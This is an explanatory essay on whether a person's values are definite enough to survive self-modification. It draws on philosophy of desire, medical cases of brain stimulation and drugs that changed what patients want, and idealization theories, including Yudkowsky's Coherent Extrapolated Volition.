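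In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in books, work and conversation, and thinks joking is a waste of time. He doesn't want to stop preferring seriousness, but he wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity slightly more, like his friend Gail. If he spends more time with her, he will probably change in that direction. His first-order values count against the change, but his second-order desire counts in favour of it.

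Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so being about another desire gives it no special authority. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question again. A gay man from a strict religious family may want not to be attracted to men, and that wish may be much less a part of who he is than the attraction is. Ruth's wish to be rid of her fatigue could likewise come from an employer who admires people who work late.

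Second-order desires can also change with the time of day. Ruth may wish in the morning that she didn't want the radio, and be glad at nine in the evening that she loves it. Frankfurt later suggested that a person identifies with a desire when they are satisfied with it and have no interest in changing it. This describes someone whose conflict is over, but it doesn't show that the conflict was resolved correctly; the woman in the jazz cult, for example, may have no doubts. Asking a calmer or better-informed Ruth isn't enough either, because an idealized Ruth might approve of whatever values the idealization had given her.

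### A veto, not a definition

The approval test works best as a veto. If Ruth understands that an edit would make her stop loving her daughter, and rejects it both morning and evening, the engineer has a good reason not to make it, even if many of her other values are indefinite. Her clear refusal doesn't depend on settling them. To guard against a series of edits like Gandhi's, the engineer can ask her about the whole series as well as the next step.

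The veto can block an improvement or let a loss through. A slave-owner could use it to block any change that would make him care about his slaves. People also sometimes agree to give up part of what they value. The original Gandhi approves of the first five pills, but taking them makes him less of a pacifist. Nor does a refusal prove that an edit would change anyone's values, since Ruth might turn down a harmless one because the procedure frightens her.

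Approval also can't define what it means to have the same values after many edits. If Ruth's values are the same on Tuesday as on Monday, and the same on Wednesday as on Tuesday, then they must be the same on Wednesday as on Monday. But Monday's Ruth can approve of Tuesday's Ruth, and Tuesday's Ruth of Wednesday's, even if Monday's Ruth would be horrified by Wednesday's.

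## Medical treatments that have changed what people want

Nobody can yet delete a single motive, as Ruth hopes to, but doctors have changed what some people want by stimulating their brains or giving them drugs. These patients are only a rough guide to self-modification, because they were ill and most agreed to treatment without intending to change what they wanted. Still, the treatments act directly on the brain, and some can be switched off, so researchers can compare what the same person wants with and without the treatment.

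### Two patients with electrodes in their brains

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin of the chest. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a man who had the operation after 46 years of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Within six months, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

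Mr. B. had never cared much about music, but his taste had stayed the same for decades. He liked the Rolling Stones best, then the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, listened to almost nothing else for years, and never got tired of the songs. But whenever the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Johnny Cash and played his old favourites again.

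So his taste for the Rolling Stones had survived, much as the rats in the salt experiment had a hidden disposition to want salt. Anyone who watched Mr. B. while the current was on would have thought the taste was gone. Ruth's love of the radio might survive her edit in the same way, but if only tiredness could bring it back and she never got tired again, its survival would be little comfort to her.

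This is a single case, and nobody switched the current on and off without Mr. B.'s knowledge to see what music he would play. Mantione and colleagues doubt that the music was a new obsession, because he enjoyed it and wasn't upset when he couldn't listen. They consider it possible that the music suited his new confidence. The current may have changed his taste directly, or it may have relieved his illness and made him more confident, which then led him to like confident songs.

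Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow and difficult. Three years after doctors began stimulating his brain with an electric current, the treatment let him move but had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make his own decisions. When the doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned, but he couldn't leave his bed. No setting left him both clear-headed and able to move, so he had to choose between living bedridden in a nursing home and living with mania on a psychiatric ward.

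The doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose to be manic and live on a ward, and a psychiatric hospital admitted him under a legal order, as he had wished.

It matters that they asked him with the current off. If he had chosen the mania while he was manic, the mania might have produced the answer, just as the nudge towards adoption produced the father's approval of it. With the current off, he could think clearly, and he had already lived in both states, so he probably knew more about what he was choosing than someone deciding whether to become a vampire. But that state wasn't neutral either, since a man who can't get out of bed may accept almost anything to be able to move. His choice also doesn't mean that he approved of what he would want when manic. He may have accepted the mania so that he could walk, as Gandhi accepted a little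 less pacifism for the money.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two ways a treatment can interfere with medical decisions. It can affect whether a patient is able to decide at all, or which option the patient picks. They argue that doctors should use the reversibility of deep brain stimulation to find out what a patient authentically prefers. Otherwise the stimulation will usually be on when the patient is asked. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out that people who take pills decide every day whether to continue, often when the last dose has partly worn off. Stimulation continues until somebody decides to stop it.

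Ruth's engineer could restore her fatigue for an evening and ask her again. If she gave the same answer tired and rested, fatigue probably wasn't determining it. If her answers differed, the engineer would still need a reason to trust one over the other.

### A drug that creates wants

Dopamine agonists are drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. Doctors prescribe them mainly for Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes people with Parkinson's as generally cautious, industrious and not inclined to seek novelty, which makes this behavior surprising.

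Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. According to the same review, between 1.7 and 6.1 per cent of people with Parkinson's gamble pathologically, compared with 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the general public at some time in their lives. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports rates from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent for compulsions of all kinds in studies of Parkinson's patients. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found such compulsions in only 9 of 217 patients in Shanghai, about 4 per cent.

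Those figures include patients who weren't taking agonists. *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* calls the DOMINION study the main source on how common the compulsions are. DOMINION covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, and the researchers found at least one compulsion in 17 per cent of those taking an agonist and 7 per cent of those who weren't.

DOMINION wasn't a randomized trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But *Parkinson's Disease*, an article on impulsivity and these disorders, gives two further reasons to blame the drugs. The compulsions are uncommon in untreated patients, and people who take agonists for other illnesses are also at high risk. Most people who take the drugs never develop compulsions, though a personal or family history of addiction makes them more likely. A doctor can't predict with any confidence how the drugs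 will affect a particular patient.

Someone who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist may hate it. If so, they have gained a want without gaining a value, since people can want things they don't like. Milder cases are less clear, such as patients who become more creative or productive and may be pleased. If a man takes up painting while on the drug and loves it, it would be odd to say that he doesn't value painting just because a drug started it, since many people's lifelong interests began just as accidentally.

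Reducing the drug can also weaken desires other than the compulsion. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that some patients become more apathetic when stimulation works well and doctors reduce their dopamine drugs. A dose low enough to stop a patient gambling might therefore also leave him less interested in seeing his friends.

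### A drug that weakens them

Drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone from the gut, have the opposite effect. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, and some patients unexpectedly reported that they had also lost interest in drinking. Researchers have since tested one of these drugs, semaglutide, in people with alcohol use disorder.

The largest of these trials is *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026). For 26 weeks, 108 people with obesity who were seeking treatment for their drinking received weekly injections of either semaglutide or salt water. All were also offered talking therapy. Because the semaglutide pen might click, participants wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones during the injections.

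At the start, the participants drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. By the end, this had fallen by about 12 days with semaglutide and 8 with the placebo. Craving, scored from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo, so most of the fall also happened without the drug. The participants reported their own drinking and may have overstated their improvement, since a chemical trace of alcohol in the blood didn't fall in the placebo group. It did fall in the semaglutide group, which makes a real effect of the drug more believable.

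Two smaller trials gave mixed results. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), Hendershot and colleagues tested low doses on 48 people who weren't seeking treatment. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave semaglutide tablets to 50 people who were seeking treatment.

| Trial | Lower with semaglutide than with placebo | No clear difference |
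|---|---|---|
| Hendershot and colleagues, 9 weeks | Weekly craving, drinks on each drinking day | Number of drinking days, average drinks per day overall |
| Klausen and colleagues, 26 weeks | Craving, heavy drinking days, total alcohol | Days without alcohol, cigarettes smoked |
| Schacht and colleagues, 8 weeks | Everyday craving, heavy drinking days | Craving when shown alcohol in the laboratory, average drinks per day overall |

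Schacht's trial was mainly designed to measure the laboratory craving in the last row. People on the placebo in that trial were better at guessing which treatment they were getting, so expectations may have caused some of the other differences. The same could be true of Klausen's trial, even though it was blinded, because nausea may have revealed who was taking semaglutide. It affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group.

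Nausea could also reduce drinking without changing how much anyone wants a drink. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, list it among several possible explanations, along with weight loss, feeling full sooner and a weaker response to reward in the brain. *Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?* describes some evidence for the last of these, a trial in which an older drug, exenatide, reduced the response to alcohol cues in part of the brain's reward system. But the drug didn't reduce heavy drinking in the group as a whole, so a weaker response in the brain doesn't always change behaviour.

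Semaglutide also changed how people felt about food. In Klausen's trial, 35 per cent of the semaglutide group lost their appetite, compared with 15 per cent of the placebo group, and 24 per cent developed an aversion to food, compared with 2 per cent. The drug was partly meant to make people want less food, but few people would ask to find food unpleasant.

According to Singh and Das, no trial has found that people keep drinking less after they stop taking semaglutide. So far, the drug seems to suppress a drive more than it replaces a value. The trials also didn't measure the values that drinking can serve. A man who met his friends in the pub every Friday might still want their company without the beer, or he might stop going, and his craving score would be the same either way.

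### How often stimulation changes personality

Cases like Mr. B.'s may seem more common than they are because they are memorable. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes a person's personality, identity or sense of self. They concluded that ethicists had built a large debate on very little data. Pugh and colleagues report that only about one in eight of the first-hand studies provided significant evidence of a link, and they agree that such changes seem to be relatively rare.

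Wilt and colleagues found very little evidence that deep brain stimulation changes broad traits such as extraversion, though most of the studies were small and only one was a randomized trial. In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, stimulated patients had much the same personalities as patients treated only with drugs, but both groups differed from healthy people. This suggests the disease may change people more than the stimulation does.

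But people who look back often report a change. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 12 of 17 stimulated patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their 17 close relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry and low moods. Two thirds of a second group, who had a drug pump instead of electrodes, said they had become less conscientious. Memory may exaggerate such changes, and the disease, which gets worse over the years, may account for some of them. Patients may also miss changes that their families see. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, families rated patients as more apathetic and less inhibited after the operation than the patients rated themselves.

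Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked patients with Parkinson's, before surgery, which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. Many named a cheerful one, such as humour or optimism. Before the operation, and again 6 and 12 months after it, each patient and a partner or other carer rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics at the time, so the comparison did not rely on memory. Among the 49 pairs who finished the study, the average ratings rose. By the patients' own ratings, 23 showed at least one of the characteristics clearly more than before and 4 showed at least one clearly less.

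This is the best evidence here for someone in Ruth's position, because the patients themselves chose what to protect. It is reassuring on average, but about one patient in twelve lost some of what they had most wanted to keep, and there was no comparison group of similar patients who didn't have surgery.

The ratings also measured how strongly people showed a characteristic, not how much they valued it. A woman who is too depressed to joke may care about humour as much as ever. Wilt and colleagues treat values and goals as a layer of personality separate from traits, and found few studies of that layer. Most of the evidence that stimulation leaves people unchanged is therefore about traits, and is weak evidence of whether their values changed.

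Part of the disagreement is about what "personality" means. *Becoming more oneself?*, an article on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses a definition that includes movement and sensation. Under that definition, stopping a patient's tremor changes their personality.

Pugh and colleagues also doubt that switching the current on and off can reveal what causes a change in personality. A patient may be healthier and have a different personality when it is on, and both effects may disappear when it is off. This could happen whether the current changed the personality directly or getting better changed it. To tell which, researchers would need to compare these patients with others who had recovered just as much without stimulation, who are hard to find because stimulation is usually a last resort. Pugh and colleagues think it matters more whether a change is good or bad for the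 patient than how it came about. Ruth might agree, because if she stopped caring about the radio, it would make little difference to her whether the edit had removed the feeling itself or only the tiredness behind it.

### Who still counts as the same person

Studies of personality change often rely on patients and relatives to say whether someone is different, so it matters how people make that judgement. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people about imaginary changes to a mind. In one story, a man has part of his brain replaced after an accident. In different versions he loses his memories, his ability to recognize objects or his conscience, among other things. People were least likely to think he was still the same person when he lost his conscience.

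In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols questioned 248 relatives and carers of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages a person's concern for others, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Families of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else, and families of people with ALS were the least likely. Moral change was the best predictor of this feeling, while memory loss made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for other changes.

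These diseases rarely make people more honest or generous, so the families may have been responding to the patient having become morally worse rather than to moral change in general.

Kevin Tobia tested whether the direction of a change affects people's judgments of identity in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015). Gage was an American railway foreman who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his head in 1848. According to the usual story, he was so much ruder and less reliable afterwards that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia told some people that a kind man became cruel after the accident, and others that a cruel man became kind. People were more inclined to say that he was no longer the same person when he had changed for the worse.

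Participants in these experiments judged whether someone was still the same person, not whether their values were the same, and their answers are easy to misread. A wife who says that her husband isn't the man she married usually means that he is very different, not that he is literally someone else. Read this way, the findings are more relevant to Ruth, who is asking how much of what she cares about will survive, whether or not she remains the same individual.

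### When "the same values" partly means "good values"

Both of Tobia's stories involved one kind character and one cruel one, and the difference between the two was equally large in each story, but people's answers depended partly on which came first. Sameness doesn't depend on order, so if Ruth's values on Tuesday are the same as her values on Monday, the reverse is also true. If people judge values in the way they judged these stories, then they are judging more than whether the values are the same.

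This makes relatives less reliable judges of an edit. Suppose the rested Ruth is patient on the phone and no longer makes her valid complaints. Her daughter might say that Ruth is finally her old self, although Ruth has lost something she cared about. If an equally large change had made Ruth complain more, her daughter might have said that Ruth had become someone else. Studies that ask families whether a patient has changed may likewise miss some changes that families welcome.

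People judging whether someone's values were preserved also disagree about what is good. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to count the traits they approve of as part of someone's "true self". When a man was attracted to other men but believed he should resist it, liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction belonged to his true self. If an edit removed that attraction, a liberal and a conservative might disagree about whether it had preserved his values, even if they agreed about exactly what had changed in his brain.

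The engineer can avoid some of this by asking separately whether the edit reversed any comparison that Ruth definitely made before it, and whether the change is an improvement. A slave-owner who comes to care about his slaves' freedom has changed his values for the better. If we called that preservation because we approve of it, an engineer could make any change he thought was good for Ruth and tell her that she was still herself.

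Some slave-owners may have cared about cruelty all along, and the change may only have made them apply this concern to people they had ignored. Evidence that this was true of a particular slave-owner has to come from the man himself, for example that he used to look away when his overseer used the whip. The fact that his new values are better isn't evidence that he already had them.

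## Whether reflection would lead a person to one definite set of values

A slave-owner who looked away from whippings may have cared about cruelty without admitting it. To find out, we could ask what he would want if he knew how his slaves lived, could imagine it vividly and had thought it through. Some philosophers hold that what a person really values just is what they would want after this kind of improvement, which is called idealization. If they are right, Ruth's values would be definite as long as an idealized Ruth would give one definite answer, even though the actual Ruth contradicts herself about her evenings and her answers depend on who asks.

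### What a better-informed self would want

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's good is what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of everything he could do. The pseudonymous crazy88, co-author of an online essay on such theories, explains why this idea needs correcting. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and so would have no wish to look. Later philosophers therefore asked what the fully informed version would advise the actual person to want.

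Peter Railton worked out a version of this in 1986. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to their ends. He calls the resulting person A+. Something is good for A if A+ would want it for himself if he were in A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realizing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

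According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wish, which those same facts explain. But Railton asks in a footnote whether A+ is definite enough for the theory to work, and gives two tentative reasons for thinking it is. First, we can often say how someone's desires would change if they learned one fact, and a series of such small changes might lead all the way to A+. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is a big "if". Second, people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so specifying all of A+'s beliefs might also determine his desires. This depends on a second big "if", whether the description of A+ does specify all his beliefs.

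Lonnie is an easy case because he already wants to feel well and is only mistaken about the means. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) considers something a person might want for its own sake. David, also miserable abroad, is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival nearby. Would an ideal David want him to go to the festival? If we can tell only by already knowing that music is good for David, the theory seems circular. If we can tell because David loves music now, his good depends on his present desires. And if an ideal David would merely come to love music, it is unclear why that should matter to a David who feels nothing for it. Railton could fairly reply to the first point that there can be a fact about David that we don't know. The last point is harder to answer, and it applies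 to Ruth, whose question about the radio is also about an end.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions to be imagining it as fully as possible. Ruth would have to imagine her quiet evenings in full and then see whether she wanted to want them.

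Lewis also asks who "we" are. If the word covers everybody, the theory needs everybody to respond in the same way. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the possibility that they won't a recurring problem for such theories. Smith (1989), in another paper for the symposium, ties moral rightness to what all rational creatures would desire if they reasoned by valid principles. He accepts that if there are no such principles, then strictly speaking nothing is right, though we might settle for a weaker, relative notion. Ruth needs much less agreement. Other people can reach any values by reflecting, as long as the different ways she herself might reflect all lead her to the same values.

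### Extrapolating a volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used a similar idea to propose that a very powerful AI system should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He called what a person would want after such changes their volition. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is to have box B.

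In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. Someone who could inspect Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred of Steve, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky doesn't assume that every question about a volition has an answer. He uses three measures of how uncertain or remote an answer is:

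- *Spread* is the range of things a person might come to want. For example, there may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Ruth's volition would have a large spread if she were equally likely to end up keeping the radio or giving it up.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got a banana you wouldn't want it, but if you didn't get one you would complain. Ruth would be muddled if she missed the radio whenever she worked and missed work whenever she listened.
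- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At a short distance they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need years of education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the answer incomprehensible.

When the extrapolation diverges, the system is supposed to leave people's options open until they decide for themselves. It should do less as spread, muddle and distance increase, and Yudkowsky wants these to weaken recommendations faster than warnings. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

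If the uncertainty is too great, the system should ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky would let it try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", but not search through definitions until one gave an answer. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, and that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind the latter as long as the results are good to live with. So his proposal doesn't depend on volitions being fully definite, though it would achieve little if they were mostly indefinite.

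### Nothing for the procedure to hold fixed

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this kind of theory attractive but doubts that idealization can supply an authoritative standard. He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a particular slot in its code. We could make Clippy far better informed and more intelligent, and check the slot to make sure its goal hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need to do this to find out what Clippy values, because we could just read the slot.

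Carlsmith assumes that people have no separate part of the mind that holds their values. Their beliefs, feelings and habits are jumbled together, and an idealization procedure is supposed to turn the jumble into a definite set of values. We can't tell the procedure to leave the person's values unchanged, because on this theory their values are whatever the procedure produces. Nor can we pick the most accurate procedure, because there is no right answer to check it against until it has finished.

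Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Should the ideal version of her have read it? Beforehand she would call the effect brainwashing, and afterwards she would say that the book had opened her eyes. One suggested test is to distrust any influence that would have worked regardless of its message. But that test would count against people's attachment to whichever town they were born in, which hardly anyone calls brainwashing. The novel would pass the test, since it works because of what it says.

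The engineer could avoid some of this by holding fixed whatever Ruth is already definite about, and rejecting any procedure that made her indifferent to her daughter. That would rule out the worst results. But the slave-owner also had definite preferences, and a procedure that protected all of them could never correct them, even though correcting such preferences is a large part of the purpose of idealization.

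### An adviser who knows everything

Most of these theories give the improved person full information, or at least all the relevant information. Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain to the original Joe what the patterns compute, except that it is a bit like happiness and probably not conscious. Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Joe can't, or he may have become an alien whose wishes no longer matter to Joe. Few people would decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy, and it isn't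 obvious why decisions about humans should be different.

Even full information may not settle the matter. If Ruth understood every fact about the radio and her work, she would still have to decide how much each was worth to her. Carlsmith thinks people should expect this if they doubt that facts can determine what to want, since the doubt applies as much to a complete set of facts as to a partial one.

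Other philosophers had already questioned whether the idea of a fully informed adviser makes sense. J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are presented. A patient may accept an operation if told that 90 people in 100 survive it, but refuse if told that 10 die. Telling the patient both doesn't settle which description should have more influence, and a life can be described in far more ways than a survival rate can.

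crazy88 sets out four objections that David Sobel raised in 1994. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so Ruth would have a different ideal adviser at 30 and at 60, and the two might disagree. The second and third start from the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a simple life after living a hundred others is very different from living it, so the final judgement could be wrong. The process might also drive the adviser mad, and anyone who could survive it might be too unlike Ruth to advise her. The fourth is that an adviser used to perfection might think Ruth would be better off dead, much as people now might think they would be better off dead than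 living with severe brain damage.

Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that there could be one such adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity. Each life changes the person who lives it. To appreciate both from the inside, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer one. Rosati also asked why anyone should care what the adviser wants. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

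Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests asking instead what a person would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. That would keep Ruth's adviser recognizable, but the answer would depend on what we count as something she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals about who to be among their present motives. The adviser's verdict would then reflect something the person already cares about.

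Another reply is to replace the single adviser with a parliament. crazy88 considers simulating many versions of a person, who have developed differently from different starting times, and letting them vote and trade. This gives a way to combine the advisers' views, and it deals with the problem of memory because no version has to live every life. But that also means no member has lived all the lives under discussion, and the result depends on which versions are included. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane. The members would also need a rule for combining their views, and different rules can give different winners, as with Ruth's love of quiet, curiosity and ambition.

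These objections are a bigger problem for defining Ruth's values than for discovering them. A theory that defines her values as whatever her adviser would say needs exactly one adviser. But if she only wants better evidence about herself, a parliament that disagreed about the radio and agreed about her daughter would still be useful.

### The order of experiences

Railton's hope that many small changes add up to one result depends on their order not mattering. Carlsmith doubts that order is irrelevant. In ordinary life, for example, someone might meet a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If they had met someone else first, they might have reacted to Seneca quite differently.

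Whether the order of experiences affects a person's final values depends on how each experience changes those values. Suppose Ruth gives quiet a weight of 0.5 in her decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading a monk's memoir would move the weight halfway from its current value to 1, and reading an inventor's biography would move it halfway to 0. If she reads the memoir first, the weight goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she reads the biography first, it goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. She ends up with different values even though she has the same information. Rereading wouldn't bring the weight to a single value either. If she alternated between the books for years, it would end up at about two thirds after each reading of the memoir and one third after each reading of the biography. But if the memoir always added 0.2 and the biography always subtracted 0.1, reading each once would bring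 her to 0.6 in either order.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, by Nate Soares and Yudkowsky (2025), gives anecdotal evidence that human reflection depends on accidents. The essay mentions several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day when they were about five to seven years old. They don't think the thought was inevitable. If something had distracted them that day, they might not have had it later, or it might not have had the same effect. But people can misremember their childhoods, and nobody knows what these people would have believed otherwise. The pricing experiments are better evidence on a smaller scale, since the first number students considered affected the prices they gave afterwards, although those students had no reason to reflect for long.

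Longer reflection might cancel out such accidents, or it might make them permanent. Soares and Yudkowsky expect a mind that keeps revising itself to reach a reflective equilibrium, where its main preferences stop changing. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Like the book-loving program, it judges its goal by that same goal, so it finds nothing to correct. A mind with a different goal would have no more reason to change. Even if Ruth's values eventually stopped changing, a small difference at the start might have led them to settle elsewhere.

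Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, raises a related problem for coherent extrapolated volition. To work out what people would want if they had grown up further together, a system would have to predict how a culture develops. Dearnaley argues that a culture is probably chaotic, as the weather is, so tiny differences grow into large ones. If an error in the forecast starts at one millionth of the full range of possibilities and doubles every five years, after a century it covers about the whole range and the forecast is worthless. Forecasting another 50 years would require starting information about 1,000 times as accurate. New technology makes forecasting even harder, because anyone who could predict a future discovery in detail would have made it already. If AI systems help to shape the culture, a forecast would have to include their decisions too.

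Dearnaley allows that some things may be easier to predict than others, as the climate is easier to predict than the weather. We can predict that July will be warmer than January in ten years' time, but not whether it will rain on a given day. Similarly, it may be possible to predict that people will go on loving their children, but not which music they will love.

But an unpredictable outcome can still be definite. A chaotic system may have exactly one future, given its exact present state. An engineer who ran the emulated Ruth twice with the same inputs would get the same answer both times. However, the answer might have been different if a bird had sung outside while she was thinking. If birdsong can change whether Ruth ends up caring about quiet, her present values don't determine it, and it seems arbitrary to say that she valued quiet all along.

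### Who chooses the procedure

If Ruth would choose the radio after some kinds of reflection and work after others, perhaps she should decide which kind counts. Carlsmith considers letting people make this decision based on their present attitudes and finds three difficulties.

People may be as confused about how to reflect as about anything else. For example, someone may want to decide calmly but also suspect that she is only honest when she is upset. She can't settle this by using the best procedure, because she doesn't know which procedure is best, just as a group that disagrees about how to vote can't settle the disagreement by voting. Her choice of procedure might even depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather or what she had for breakfast.

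It is also unclear why a person's views about procedures for reflection should overrule her other desires. When Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, he relies partly on Fred's wish not to hate anyone. Most of us are glad of the result, but it is open to Watson's objection to Frankfurt's theory, that a desire doesn't gain special authority by being about another desire.

Finally, Ruth could be wrong about the procedure. Suppose she decides to trust whatever she concludes after a year of silent study, and then learns that the study would make her stop caring about her daughter. She would probably take this as a reason to distrust the study, but she can't if her present choice of procedure is final.

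So perhaps the right procedure is the one that an idealized Ruth would choose. Carlsmith objects that this is circular, because we need a procedure to know which idealized Ruth to ask. We could instead accept any procedure that the resulting person would choose again, but this test would allow brainwashing. Someone who brainwashed Ruth into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it.

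There is also no obvious place to stop checking. Suppose Ruth's values are whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years, provided that another ten copies approved every step. The test could just as well require a hundred copies, or another layer of approval. Ruth has to stop somewhere, but the stopping point is supposed to determine what her values are, so an arbitrary stopping point gives arbitrary values.

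Yudkowsky answered part of this in 2004. He agrees that asking what wisdom would mean to you if you were wiser is circular, because you would first need to know what counts as wiser. But you can ask what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then let that improved self choose the next improvement, and continue until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circle because each step starts from a person who is already specified. It is a good way to begin, but a different first step could still lead to a different final answer.

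### How much agreement would be enough

These difficulties would matter less if most reasonable procedures led to the same values. Carlsmith accepts that they might, and that much about his values would still be definite even if they didn't. He thinks few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats. If he spent his life on either, he would be making a mistake by the standards of almost all of those selves. Some ways of living can be clear mistakes even if there is no exact boundary around what counts as one, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs defines baldness.

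Suppose an engineer could predict 100 versions of Ruth, each the result of a different reasonable way of reflecting. All 100 still love their daughter, none wants to be cruel, 55 keep the radio and 45 give it up. Ruth's love for her daughter is then as definite as this kind of theory can make it. The majority for keeping the radio shouldn't count as an answer, because it could change if the engineer included a few more ways of reflecting. Yudkowsky's rule about warnings fits this case well. If 90 of the 100 would bitterly regret an edit, Ruth has a good reason to refuse it, even if those 90 disagree about what they want instead.

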